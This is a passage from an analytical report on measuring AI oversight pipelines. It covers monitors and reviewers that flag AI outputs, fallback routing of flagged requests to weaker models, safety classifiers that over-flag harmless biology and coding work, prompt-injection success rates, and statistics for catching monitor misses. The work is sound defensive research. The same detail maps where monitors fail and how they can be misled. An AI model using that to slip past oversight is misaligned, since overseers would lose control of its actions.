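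The apparent gains from revision are even weaker evidence, since all five came from one file. The first round also used identical instructions in all three versions, yet its results ranged from 14 to 20, so ordinary variation between runs was larger than the effect of revision.

Kwon originally treated the 24 runs as independent, which made the difference between 22 and 14 detections look statistically significant (p = 0.017). But the three runs on each file usually gave the same result. Treating each file as one observation raised the p-value to 0.0625, and no comparison between versions remained significant.

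Eight files can establish little. If two versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win on any file where they differ. The chance that the same version wins on all five such files is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Six wins out of six would meet the threshold, at about 3%. Kwon estimates that a reliable test would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and says that rerunning the same eight files would not solve the problem.

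### An audit and a second look

AI "scribes" listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In published audits, their most common error is omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can detect omissions, using pairs of notes in which one was complete and the other contained a single error. Judges that read the consultation and then assessed the whole note were good at noticing added or altered facts, but close to chance at noticing missing ones.

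Breaking the task into stages helped. In the two-stage pipeline, one model lists the important facts from the consultation without seeing the note, and another checks whether the note contains each fact. The three-stage pipeline adds an audit before the check to remove unsupported or duplicate facts and grade the rest by severity. It also rechecks any fact that the checking model marks as absent.

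Fox and colleagues ran both pipelines with two different checking models on the same 131 notes with missing facts and 47 complete ones. "Correct ordering" in the table is how often the pipeline scored the incomplete note below its complete twin, with ties counting as half, so chance is 50%. The other columns describe how the pipelines would do on single notes, with thresholds chosen to keep false alarms below 10%:

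| Checking model | Pipeline | Correct ordering | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two-stage | 80.1% | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| First | Three-stage | 75.2% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Second | Two-stage | 79.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| Second | Three-stage | 82.4% | 14.5% | 4.3% |

With the first checking model, the two-stage pipeline ordered more pairs correctly but caught slightly fewer incomplete notes. With the second, both results reversed. These are single runs without significance tests, and the two models used different amounts of reasoning, so chance or settings may explain some of the differences. But a developer who chose between the pipelines based on tests with one checking model could not safely assume that the choice would hold for another.

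The second look is the part of this pipeline closest to a reviewer of flags. With the first checking model, it covered 299 facts marked as absent and reversed 79 of those verdicts (26%). It could reverse a verdict only by quoting the passage in the note that contained the fact. The final results barely changed. The catch rate was 17.6% without the second look and 18.3% with it, and correct ordering was 76.3% without it and 75.2% with it.

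Some reversals may have removed flags that the test counted as correct. In a quarter of these notes, the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left another full mention elsewhere. An AI reviewer that found the remaining mention on a second look would dismiss the flag, and a doctor might agree. The second-look stage accounted for about a third of the pipeline's cost per note, excluding the listing and audit of facts, and had no measurable benefit.

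A pipeline can also lose correct flags in its final calculation. The three-stage pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact lowered the average score by less than three percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught only 7.6% of incomplete notes. Flagging any note that lacked a fact graded critical caught 20.6%, with the same verdicts and false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues devised this rule after seeing the results, but it also caught 27.8% of 162 incomplete notes that they had not used to devise it.

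The rule depends on the severity grades, which only the three-stage pipeline produces, so the audit was useful even though the second look was not. Loosening the rule to include less serious facts raised the catch rate to 59% on the full set of notes, but the looser rule also flagged 36% of complete notes, because good notes often leave out minor details.

### Longer and broader reviews

A reviewer that looks for more problems may reject more work without becoming better at telling good work from bad. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of a judge's instructions on 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error that doctors had identified. One version asked the judge to check for mistakes, and the other also asked it to check for missing information. The broader instructions raised the catch rate from 88% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The AUROC was about 0.8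 with either version, so the broader instructions had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a text.

Longer reasoning can improve a judge's ability to distinguish good work from bad. When Fox and colleagues let a simple judge reason at length before answering, it correctly ordered 67% of the note pairs with missing facts, up from 57%. Extra reasoning produced a similar improvement in a judge instructed to list the facts first. But a third judge, with carefully written instructions and worked examples, rose only from 63.5% to 64.9%, which could be due to chance. Even with extra reasoning, the simple judge remained well behind the two-stage pipeline, which averaged 79% over three runs with no extra reasoning at the checking stage.

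### Step-by-step monitoring

A monitor that must stop an agent before it acts cannot wait to read the agent's whole chain of reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), eight models looked for errors in 237 AI-written solutions to difficult physics questions. They either read each solution in full or read it with steps added one at a time, judging the latest step. In the step-by-step condition, a flag on any step counted as a flag on the solution.

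| | Whole solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| Flawed solutions missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions that the monitor leaves unflagged, so random guessing scores 50% on average. A monitor that checks every step has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will flag about 22% of sound 12-step solutions (1 − 0.98¹²). In the experiment, the weakest monitor flagged about 82% of sound solutions.

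Monitors missed more flawed solutions when judging step by step, even though they had more opportunities to catch them. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors use the final answer as a clue to whether the reasoning is sound, and step-by-step monitors usually have to judge without it. The difference in balanced accuracy is small, and the step-by-step figure of 61.4% lies within the confidence interval for whole solutions (60.5% to 66.6%). The experiment also changed how much context the monitors had and how many judgements they made, so it does not isolate the effect of hiding the ending.

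The same study shows that outside information can make a reviewer withdraw correct flags. Yeadon and colleagues showed monitors their earlier verdicts and the correct answer, then let them revise. Compared with only asking monitors to reconsider, revealing the answer increased the withdrawal of mistaken flags on sound solutions by 41 percentage points. It also increased the withdrawal of correct flags by 19 points on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The 19-point figure is imprecise because there were only 24 of these flawed solutions.

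False information did far more damage. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact step where a solution with a wrong answer first went wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues gave it the same solution along with the true answer, it failed to flag only 2 of these cases. When they told it that the solution's wrong answer was known to be correct, it failed to flag 98. A reviewer that receives a mistaken summary from an earlier stage might dismiss correct flags for a similar reason, even if it could have recognised the problem by itself.

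### Planted errors and the missing comparison

Researchers know exactly what a reviewer should find when they plant the errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Farrag also tried the reviewers on 11 documents in which developers had later corrected a real defect. The single reviewer found 4 of these defects and the five stages found 3, but these numbers are too small to show which is better.

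Results can change greatly when a test uses real material. Fox and colleagues ran the three-stage pipeline, with its rule for critical facts, on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. It flagged 52% of notes with a verified omission, compared with 25% in the main test. But it also flagged 22% of notes in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong, compared with 3% of the complete notes in the main test. Real notes leave out many more facts than notes with one planted omission, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the earlier review missed.

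All these reviewers were AI models, so the tests provide little evidence about human reviewers. None of the tests gave a reviewer a growing workload that might make it less accurate, as Turan's simulation did. In one study of monitored AI agents, sending people only the cases that had already been flagged improved detection.

The most important missing test would send flags from a weaker and a stronger monitor to the same reviewer, then compare the harm that gets through. The London breast-screening study did something similar with human arbitrators, but these AI studies mostly varied the number of stages or what a reviewer could see. Fox and colleagues came closest when they changed the checking model in the three-stage pipeline but kept the same list of facts and the same model for the second look. The new checking model marked 319 facts as absent, up from 299. Under the rule for critical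 facts, the pipeline then caught 29 of the 131 incomplete notes instead of 27, with one false alarm both times. This does not suggest that a better monitor made the pipeline worse, but the difference is only two notes, and nobody had shown beforehand that the new checking model was better.

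## What deployed AI systems show

Some companies already run pipelines that send flagged requests to a different model or person, and they publish some of the results. One of the most detailed public records covers Claude Fable 5, whose flagged requests go to a weaker model.

### How the Fable 5 fallback changed

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's launch post, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and users saw a notice when this happened. The classifiers were so broad that most questions about biology or chemistry triggered the switch. Anthropic later wrote that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it made the classifiers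 more precise.

Complaints began within days. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It*, which draws on TechCrunch reporting, describes researchers who triggered the switch just by asking for "secure code" or a code review. One of them, Matt Suiche, still thought it was better to start with strict safeguards and relax them over time.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks in over 99% of cases the specific behaviour that had worried the government, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement doesn't give the size of that increase. Anthropic lists secure coding and debugging among the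 uses the classifier should allow, so these flags are false alarms by the company's own standard.

The biology safeguards moved in the other direction on 7 August, when Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, mainly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then the newer Opus 5. If the retrained classifier catches everything it should, about 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no catch rate for either version. The drop in fallbacks could therefore come from a more accurate monitor, a looser threshold or both.

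Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### What the flag rates mean

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions, fewer than 5%, include both correct and mistaken flags, so a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief was wrong to read the figure as a false-positive rate of about 5%. If harmful sessions are rare, at most about 5% of harmless sessions were interrupted, but this limit applies only to the average across all users.

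For some users the share was probably much higher. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous study, tested the model on 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. They blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the classifiers were clearly flagging ordinary coursework.

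The test ran in Claude Code, where a flagged question produced an error instead of an answer from Opus. According to the models' system card (Anthropic, 2026), what happens to a flagged question depends on the product. The web and mobile apps switch to Opus automatically, while software that calls the model directly receives a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. The same false alarm might therefore give one user a slightly weaker answer and stop another user's program.

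A flag can also affect more than one request. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have fallbacks, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that their classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's messages. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If a student's question triggers a switch and the next 20 are harmless, the weaker model may answer all 20. To measure the harm from false alarms in such a product, a developer would need to count every request the weaker model handles, not just the flagged one.

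### Harmful requests and the weaker model

For misuse, d₁ is the expected harm if Fable 5 answers a harmful request, and r₁ is the expected harm if Opus answers it. The fallback is meant to make r₁ smaller than d₁, and in cybersecurity it probably does. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, and that Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

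Opus 4.8 was also more likely to refuse malicious requests in one of two tests. As a coding agent, it refused 95% of them, compared with 90% for Mythos 5. When the models could operate a computer, Opus 4.8 refused 82% and Mythos 5 refused 86%. Neither test included Fable 5's extra classifiers, so the results reflect only how the two models themselves respond.

The published tests provide less evidence about biology. Mythos 5 found and fixed errors in laboratory protocols 67% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8, and led by similar or smaller margins on several other tests of biological research. But these tests measure useful scientific work, not help with making a weapon. Anthropic based its decision to block so much biology on separate assessments, which suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere.

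The July classifier is a less convincing case for the fallback. It targeted behaviour that involved finding certain software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could find them too, so r₁ was close to d₁ for those requests. Catching nearly all of them would have prevented little direct harm, while the extra false alarms sent more ordinary programming work to the weaker model.

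This is a real example of a monitor catching a higher share of cases where the flagged route had little advantage over the default route, but it doesn't show that the stricter classifier increased total harm. The classifier may also have stopped more dangerous requests that looked similar, and it was part of Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, which had made the model unavailable to everyone.

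### Harmless requests and the weaker model

The cost of a false alarm is r₀ − d₀, the extra harm from having the weaker model handle a harmless request. The system card compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which stands in here for Fable 5 without a fallback:

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted security requests completed by a coding agent | 99.6% | 94.8% |
| Score on Terminal-Bench coding tasks | 88.0% | 82.7% |
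| Score on HealthBench patient conversations | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| Score on HealthBench Professional clinical tasks | 66.0 | 56.9 |
| Attacks that succeeded, coding | 0.41% | 2.09% |
| Attacks that succeeded, computer use | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Attacks that succeeded, web browsing | 6.5% | 0.5% |

The attacks in the last three rows are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The figures reflect the safeguards then in use, and lower attack figures are better.

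None of these rows measures how often the models write insecure code, and the system card's summary of capability tests has no such measure either. Terminal-Bench measures only whether a model completes a task. A model that completes fewer tasks may also leave more security holes, but not necessarily.

Terminal-Bench offers a rare measurement of a whole pipeline. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% with its classifiers on, and that 20.9% of its attempts switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. This score was 3.7 points below that of Mythos 5 but still above that of Opus 4.8 alone, which trailed Mythos 5 by 5.3 points. If the flagged tasks had been typical, switching would have lowered the score by only about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3).

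If the fallback caused the whole loss, the score on the affected attempts fell by about 18 points on average (3.7 / 0.209). The classifiers may have flagged tasks on which Opus 4.8 was especially weak, or changing models partway through may itself have lowered the score. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each come from 445 attempts at 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the classifiers had almost no effect there.

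The stronger model has higher medical scores, particularly on the 525 clinical conversations written by physicians. But the scores measure how well an answer meets a list of criteria, not how often it would injure a patient. An answer could lose points for leaving out useful background and still give safe advice. Opus 4.8 also graded the answers, including its own, which may have affected the comparison.

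The results on hidden instructions varied widely by task. Attacks succeeded about five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5 in coding and eleven times as often in computer use, but they succeeded more often against Mythos 5 in web browsing. The coding comparison may favour the newer model, because the testers developed the attacks against earlier ones. Updated browser safeguards reduced the success rate in the web browsing test to 0% for Mythos 5 and 0.08% for Opus 4.8.

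A better fallback can remove the disadvantage. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test in which attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. On this measure, a harmless request that fell back to Opus 5 would have been slightly safer than one that stayed with Fable 5, even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

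As in the earlier condition for false alarms, whether broad classifiers reduce total harm depends on how many harmless requests they divert for each harmful one they catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100,000 harmless health questions leads to a serious injury because the weaker model answered it, and that catching a harmful request lowers the chance of a catastrophe as bad as 10,000 serious injuries by one in a million. Each harmful request caught then prevents the equivalent of 0.01 serious injuries, which equals the harm from diverting 1,000 of those health questions.

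On these assumptions, the launch classifier would do more harm than good if it diverted 5,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Cutting the harmless diversions by 85%, to 750, would make it worthwhile if it still caught the same harmful requests. The launch version would also have been worthwhile if a catastrophe were ten times as likely or ten times as bad. Fallback rates alone cannot show whether a classifier is worthwhile, because that depends on how much harm each request would have done on the other route.

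People who already used Opus 4.8 also lost little at launch. A biology student whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8 got answers from a model they could have used the day before. The broad classifier looks harmful only when compared with a Fable 5 that answered those questions itself, which Anthropic was not yet willing to offer.

Users can compensate for a weaker model only if they know they are using it. One of Fable 5's safeguards, aimed at requests to help build advanced language models, at first weakened the answers without notifying users. The Context reports that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and that Anthropic apologised and replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. A programmer who sees the switch can check the code more carefully or ask another model, although the original flag is no more accurate than before.

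### OpenAI's routes to weaker and stronger models

OpenAI has used fallbacks in both directions. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent some requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2. This resembles Fable 5's fallback and could likewise hinder programmers doing legitimate work.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a stronger model, a reasoning model that spends longer working out its answer. OpenAI said that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests. In this system, a harmful case is a conversation in which a poor answer could put the user in danger, and flagged conversations are supposed to get a better answer than the default model would give.

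A higher catch rate is much less likely to backfire in this design, because even a false alarm sends the user to a more capable model. The main drawbacks are a slower reply and an unwanted change of style. Some ChatGPT users complained when the system switched them away from a model they preferred. Their complaints show that false alarms have a downside, but not whether distressed users fared better.

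The stronger model must also be better at the particular task. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this in its own app by changing the model's instructions. If a company sent distressed users to such a model before fixing the problem, a monitor that recognised more of them could increase harm.

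### Approval rates for permission prompts

When a pipeline sends flagged actions to a person, companies sometimes publish how often that person approves them. According to Anthropic's account of building Claude Code's auto mode, users approve 93% of permission prompts. A high approval rate can result from careful review of mostly harmless requests or from users clicking "approve" without reading, which is the explanation people often cite such figures to support.

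Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 10 and approves 99% of the prompts. A careless reviewer who rejects 7% at random approves 93%, but stops fewer than one of the 10 dangerous actions on average. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous actions. Real users also reject harmless commands because they want the agent to try something else, which lowers the approval rate without preventing harm. The high approval rate of OpenAI's reviewing model is equally hard to interpret.

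An approval rate limits how often the prompts can prevent harm. If users approve 93% of them, rejections can have prevented harm in at most 7% of cases. But to estimate r₁, a company must know which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers.

### Automated reports of child abuse material

In online child abuse investigations, people handle the flagged route on a national scale. US law requires technology companies to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to the police. Companies find much of this material with automated tools. An abusive image that nobody reports usually isn't investigated, so d₁ is close to 1. A better detector should therefore normally help, but it could do harm if the extra reports delay urgent ones.

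Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had started to let companies combine reports about the same widely shared material. It counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024, so the drop in reports is not evidence that the problem nearly halved. The totals also don't measure how much work reached the police, because many reports concern people outside the United States and some contain too little information to act on.

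Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed police, NCMEC staff and people at technology companies for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). They found that the number of reports overwhelmed investigators, who struggled to tell which ones might lead them to a child in danger. Two reports could look equally serious even if one concerned an old image and the other a person currently abusing a child. Companies often left out details that would have helped police choose between them.

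Automated detection can also make each report slower to investigate. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched files to known abuse images, but no Google employee had viewed the files. A federal appeals court ruled that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening them. Other appeals courts have taken a different view of similar searches, but where the ruling applies, reporting material that no employee has viewed can create more work for the police.

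Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigative unit has 200 hours a week. It receives 150 reports that company employees have checked, and 30 of them concern a child in immediate danger. Each report takes an hour, so the unit can examine them all. The company then introduces a better detector and stops checking the files, so the unit receives 200 reports, and 40 of them concern a child in immediate danger. Each report now takes two hours because the investigators need a warrant.

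The unit can examine only half of the new reports. If it cannot tell which are urgent, it reaches about 20 of the 40 children, whereas under the old system it reached all 30. If company employees still checked the files, each report would again take an hour and the unit could reach all 40. The public totals cannot show how often anything like this happens, because they do not record which urgent cases waited while investigators dealt with less useful reports.

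## How to measure a whole pipeline, and against what

Approval rates, fallback rates and report totals each describe one part of a pipeline. To find out whether a new monitor makes people safer, a developer has to estimate the harm from the whole pipeline at a particular threshold and load, with a particular pair of routes. A developer who switches to a new fallback model or a stricter sandbox therefore needs a new estimate, even if the monitor stays the same.

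Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use a similar quantity to decide whether a company can rely on an AI agent for a particular kind of work. Let c be the share of the agent's results that the company accepts without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. Then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

If a company accepts 70% of results without review, 84% of those are correct, and reviewers get 90% of the remaining 30% right, the pipeline's overall reliability is about 86%. This calculation counts every failure equally, so Chatrath and colleagues let a company add a separate limit on severe failures. An oversight pipeline needs such a limit if a few of its possible harms are far worse than the others.

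### Five baselines

A figure for whole-pipeline harm is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The old monitor catches 60 of these and the new one catches 80. The table shows how many harmful actions would do damage if all the actions in a row took the same route:

| Harmful actions flagged by | Number | Damage on default route | Damage on flagged route |
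|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 55 | 44 | 11 |
| New monitor only | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Old monitor only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither monitor | 15 | 6 | 12 |

Each monitor also flags 198 harmless actions. To keep the example simple, assume that harmless actions do no damage on either route. With the new monitor, 36 harmful actions do damage: 26 that the reviewer lets through and 10 that the monitor misses. Five baselines help to explain that number:

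| Arrangement | Harmful actions that do damage |
|---|---|
| New monitor | 36 |
| No monitor | 64 |
| Old monitor | 28 |
| Every action on the flagged route | 39 |
| Random flags at the new monitor's rate | 63 |
| New monitor with a perfect reviewer | 10 |

Comparing the new pipeline with *no monitor* shows whether the monitor and its flagged route do any good. Here they prevent 28 harms, so a developer who used only this baseline would judge the new monitor favorably. Comparing it with the *old monitor* shows the effect of the upgrade, which is 8 more harms.

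Comparing the pipeline with one that sends *every action on the flagged route* shows how much it gains when the monitor leaves some actions unflagged. The old monitor does much better than this baseline because it mostly leaves alone the actions that the default route handles well. The new monitor does only slightly better. A company that uses human reviewers will rarely have enough of them to review every action. It can estimate the baseline by sending them a random sample at their usual pace, but the estimate won't include how the full load would affect them.

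Comparing a monitor with *random flags* at the same rate separates the value of choosing the right cases from the value of reviewing some cases. The new monitor flags 278 actions, or 2.8% of the total, and reviewing the same number at random would prevent less than one harm. This baseline matters more when a monitor flags a large share of cases, since randomly flagging 40% would prevent 10 harms. The earlier estimate that switching typical Terminal-Bench tasks to Opus 4.8 would lower Fable 5's score by about 1.1 points was a random-flag baseline for usefulness. Random flags keep the number of reviews the same but make true flags much rarer, so real reviewers might also become more inclined to dismiss the flags they see.

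A *perfect reviewer* stops every harmful case that the monitor flags, so only the monitor's misses remain. A developer who knows which cases are harmful can calculate this baseline without an experiment. With a perfect reviewer, 10 harms would get through under the new monitor and 16 under the old one. The new monitor is therefore the better detector, and the developer may do best to improve the flagged route instead of going back to the old monitor.

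### Comparing two monitors on the same cases

A developer can compare the old and new monitors without running both routes on all 10,000 actions. As in the rule for deferring, d(x) and r(x) are a case's expected harm on the default and flagged routes. If the routes stay the same, replacing the monitor changes the harm from each case as follows:

| Case flagged by | Harm with old monitor | Harm with new monitor | Change |
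|---|---|---|---|
| Both | r(x) | r(x) | 0 |
| Neither | d(x) | d(x) | 0 |
| New monitor only | d(x) | r(x) | r(x) − d(x) |
| Old monitor only | r(x) | d(x) | d(x) − r(x) |

Only the cases on which the monitors disagree matter. If a share q₁ of all cases has a flag from the new monitor only, and a share q₂ from the old one only, the change in whole-pipeline harm per case is

ΔH = q₁ × (average of r − d where only the new monitor flags) + q₂ × (average of d − r where only the old monitor flags)

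Suppose that both monitors flag 78 of the harmless actions in the example, so each monitor flags 120 harmless actions that the other doesn't. In total, the new monitor flags 145 actions that the old one doesn't (25 harmful and 120 harmless), and the old one flags 125 that the new one doesn't. The developer runs both routes on these 270 actions.

Among the 145, the flagged route leads to 15 harms and the default route to 10, a difference of 5/145, or 0.034 per case. Among the 125, the default route leads to 4 harms and the flagged route to 1, a difference of 3/125, or 0.024 per case. Weighting each difference by how common its cases are gives 0.0145 × 0.034 + 0.0125 × 0.024, which is about 0.0008 harms per action, or 8 in 10,000 actions, matching the difference between 36 and 28.

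The paired comparison is also more precise. If the developer instead gave each monitor its own 10,000 actions, the estimated difference would typically be off by about 8 harms by chance, which is as large as the difference itself. With the paired comparison, the typical error is about 4 harms, assuming that an action's outcomes on the two routes are independent. The comparison should also include disagreements on harmless cases.

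Reviewers should judge these cases mixed in with ordinary flags. If they received only the 270 disputed actions, they would see unusually many difficult ones and might change how they work. They should also see whatever explanation each monitor would normally provide. A new monitor that highlights the wrong part of a case could worsen review even of cases that both monitors flag, and the formula assumes that this doesn't happen.

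The formula also assumes that the new monitor's workload doesn't change the reviewer's accuracy. That is plausible here, since the number of flags rises only from 258 to 278. If the number of flags doubled, the developer would also have to check whether the reviewer missed more of the cases that both monitors flag.

### Harm among the unflagged cases

A team that investigates only flagged cases never sees the monitor's misses. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

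Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a simple correction that applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. The abnormal group would then have 100 × 50/75, or about 67 cancers, and the normal group 400 × 5/40, or 50. The corrected catch rate is 67/117, or 57%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 42% to about 9%.

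The correction works only if the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that under this condition, the share of positive results that are correct needs no correction. A safety team that reads a random sample of flags can therefore estimate what share of flags are correct, but it can't estimate the catch rate without also reading unflagged cases. If the team learns of misses only through complaints, the condition fails, because whether a case gets checked then also depends on whether someone noticed the harm.

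*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better definitive test for positive results than for negative ones makes both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate look better than they are. A company would make this mistake if it investigated flagged cases thoroughly but counted every unflagged case as harmless unless someone reported it.

Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

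Even the corrected figure can be very uncertain. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected catch rate would rise from 77% to 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test, mostly those with high scores on the first test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people would be about as precise if everyone in it had the definitive test.

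So the developer has to audit a large random sample of unflagged cases. If an audit of 3,000 cases finds none that are harmful, it shows with 95% confidence only that at most about one unflagged case in a thousand is harmful. This is because, if a share p of unflagged cases is harmful, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. For any large audit that finds no harmful cases, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases audited.

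Suppose the monitor correctly flagged 800 harmful cases and left a million cases unflagged. If auditors read 3,000 of the unflagged cases and found none harmful, up to 1,000 of the million could still be harmful, so the catch rate could be as low as 800/1,800, or 44%. If they read 30,000 and found none harmful, the upper bound on missed cases would fall to 100 and the minimum catch rate would rise to 89%. Both calculations assume that the auditors recognise every harmful case they read. If they recognised only half, the upper bound would double.

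If the developer concentrates the audit on cases that scored just below the threshold, it will be better at finding misses but worse at ruling them out. Suppose 20,000 of the million unflagged cases scored just below the threshold, and the developer audits 1,500 of them and 1,500 of the rest. If 15 of the first 1,500 are harmful, there are probably about 200 misses near the threshold, which a simple random audit might not have detected. But even if the developer finds no harmful cases in the other 1,500, up to 0.2% of the remaining 980,000 could be harmful, or about 1,960.

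A developer can make the paired comparison without auditing the cases that neither monitor flags, because those cases cancel out, but must audit them to estimate total harm or the catch rate, and to notice if the default route has got worse. To estimate both monitors' catch rates, the developer can sample from each of the four groups in the comparison and scale up the results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* describes this extension of Begg and Greenes' method for up to three tests.

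### Experiments when cases share reviewers

The most familiar way to test a change in a product is to assign each case to the old or new version at random. This works badly if both versions send flags to the same reviewers. Suppose a team can review 110 flags an hour. The old monitor would raise 80 an hour if it handled all the traffic, and the new one would raise 120. If each handles a random half, the team receives 40 + 60 = 100 flags an hour and keeps up. Both groups of flags wait equally long and go to equally tired reviewers, so the experiment shows no harm from the extra load. When the company switches entirely to the new monitor, the queue grows by 10 flags an hour.

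*Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in services where customers wait in a queue. The paper divides the effect of a change, such as a new price, into a direct effect on customers' decisions at a given queue length and an indirect effect on the queue length that later customers meet. A simple comparison of individual customers captures only the direct effect.

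Delivery and ride-hailing companies often use a *switchback* experiment instead, in which the whole system switches back and forth between the two versions. For an oversight pipeline, the developer could use the old monitor for all cases in some weeks and the new one in others, in random order. Reviewers would then face the full load from whichever monitor was running. Each period must be long enough for the queue to settle, or the backlog from one monitor will count against the other. Reviewers' tiredness and habits can also carry over, and may last longer than the backlog.

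Another option is to give each monitor its own team of reviewers and assign the teams at random. Both designs randomise whole weeks or teams, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of weeks or teams than to the number of cases, even if 20 weeks of data contain a million cases. MASAI randomised individual women, so its comparison would not show any fatigue or relief that radiologists carried from one group's mammograms to the other's.

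Li and colleagues found that companies can learn more from the same switchback data if they use what they know about queues. Everyone who joins a queue must eventually be served, so the average number of people served depends on how often the server is idle. Companies can therefore also measure a price's effect on the number of customers served by measuring idle time. With a suitable model of the queue, they could even recover the total effect of a small price change from an experiment that randomised individual customers. The model could help predict delays in an oversight pipeline, but not reviewer fatigue, because its server works at the same speed however long the queue is and doesn't make more mistakes under pressure.

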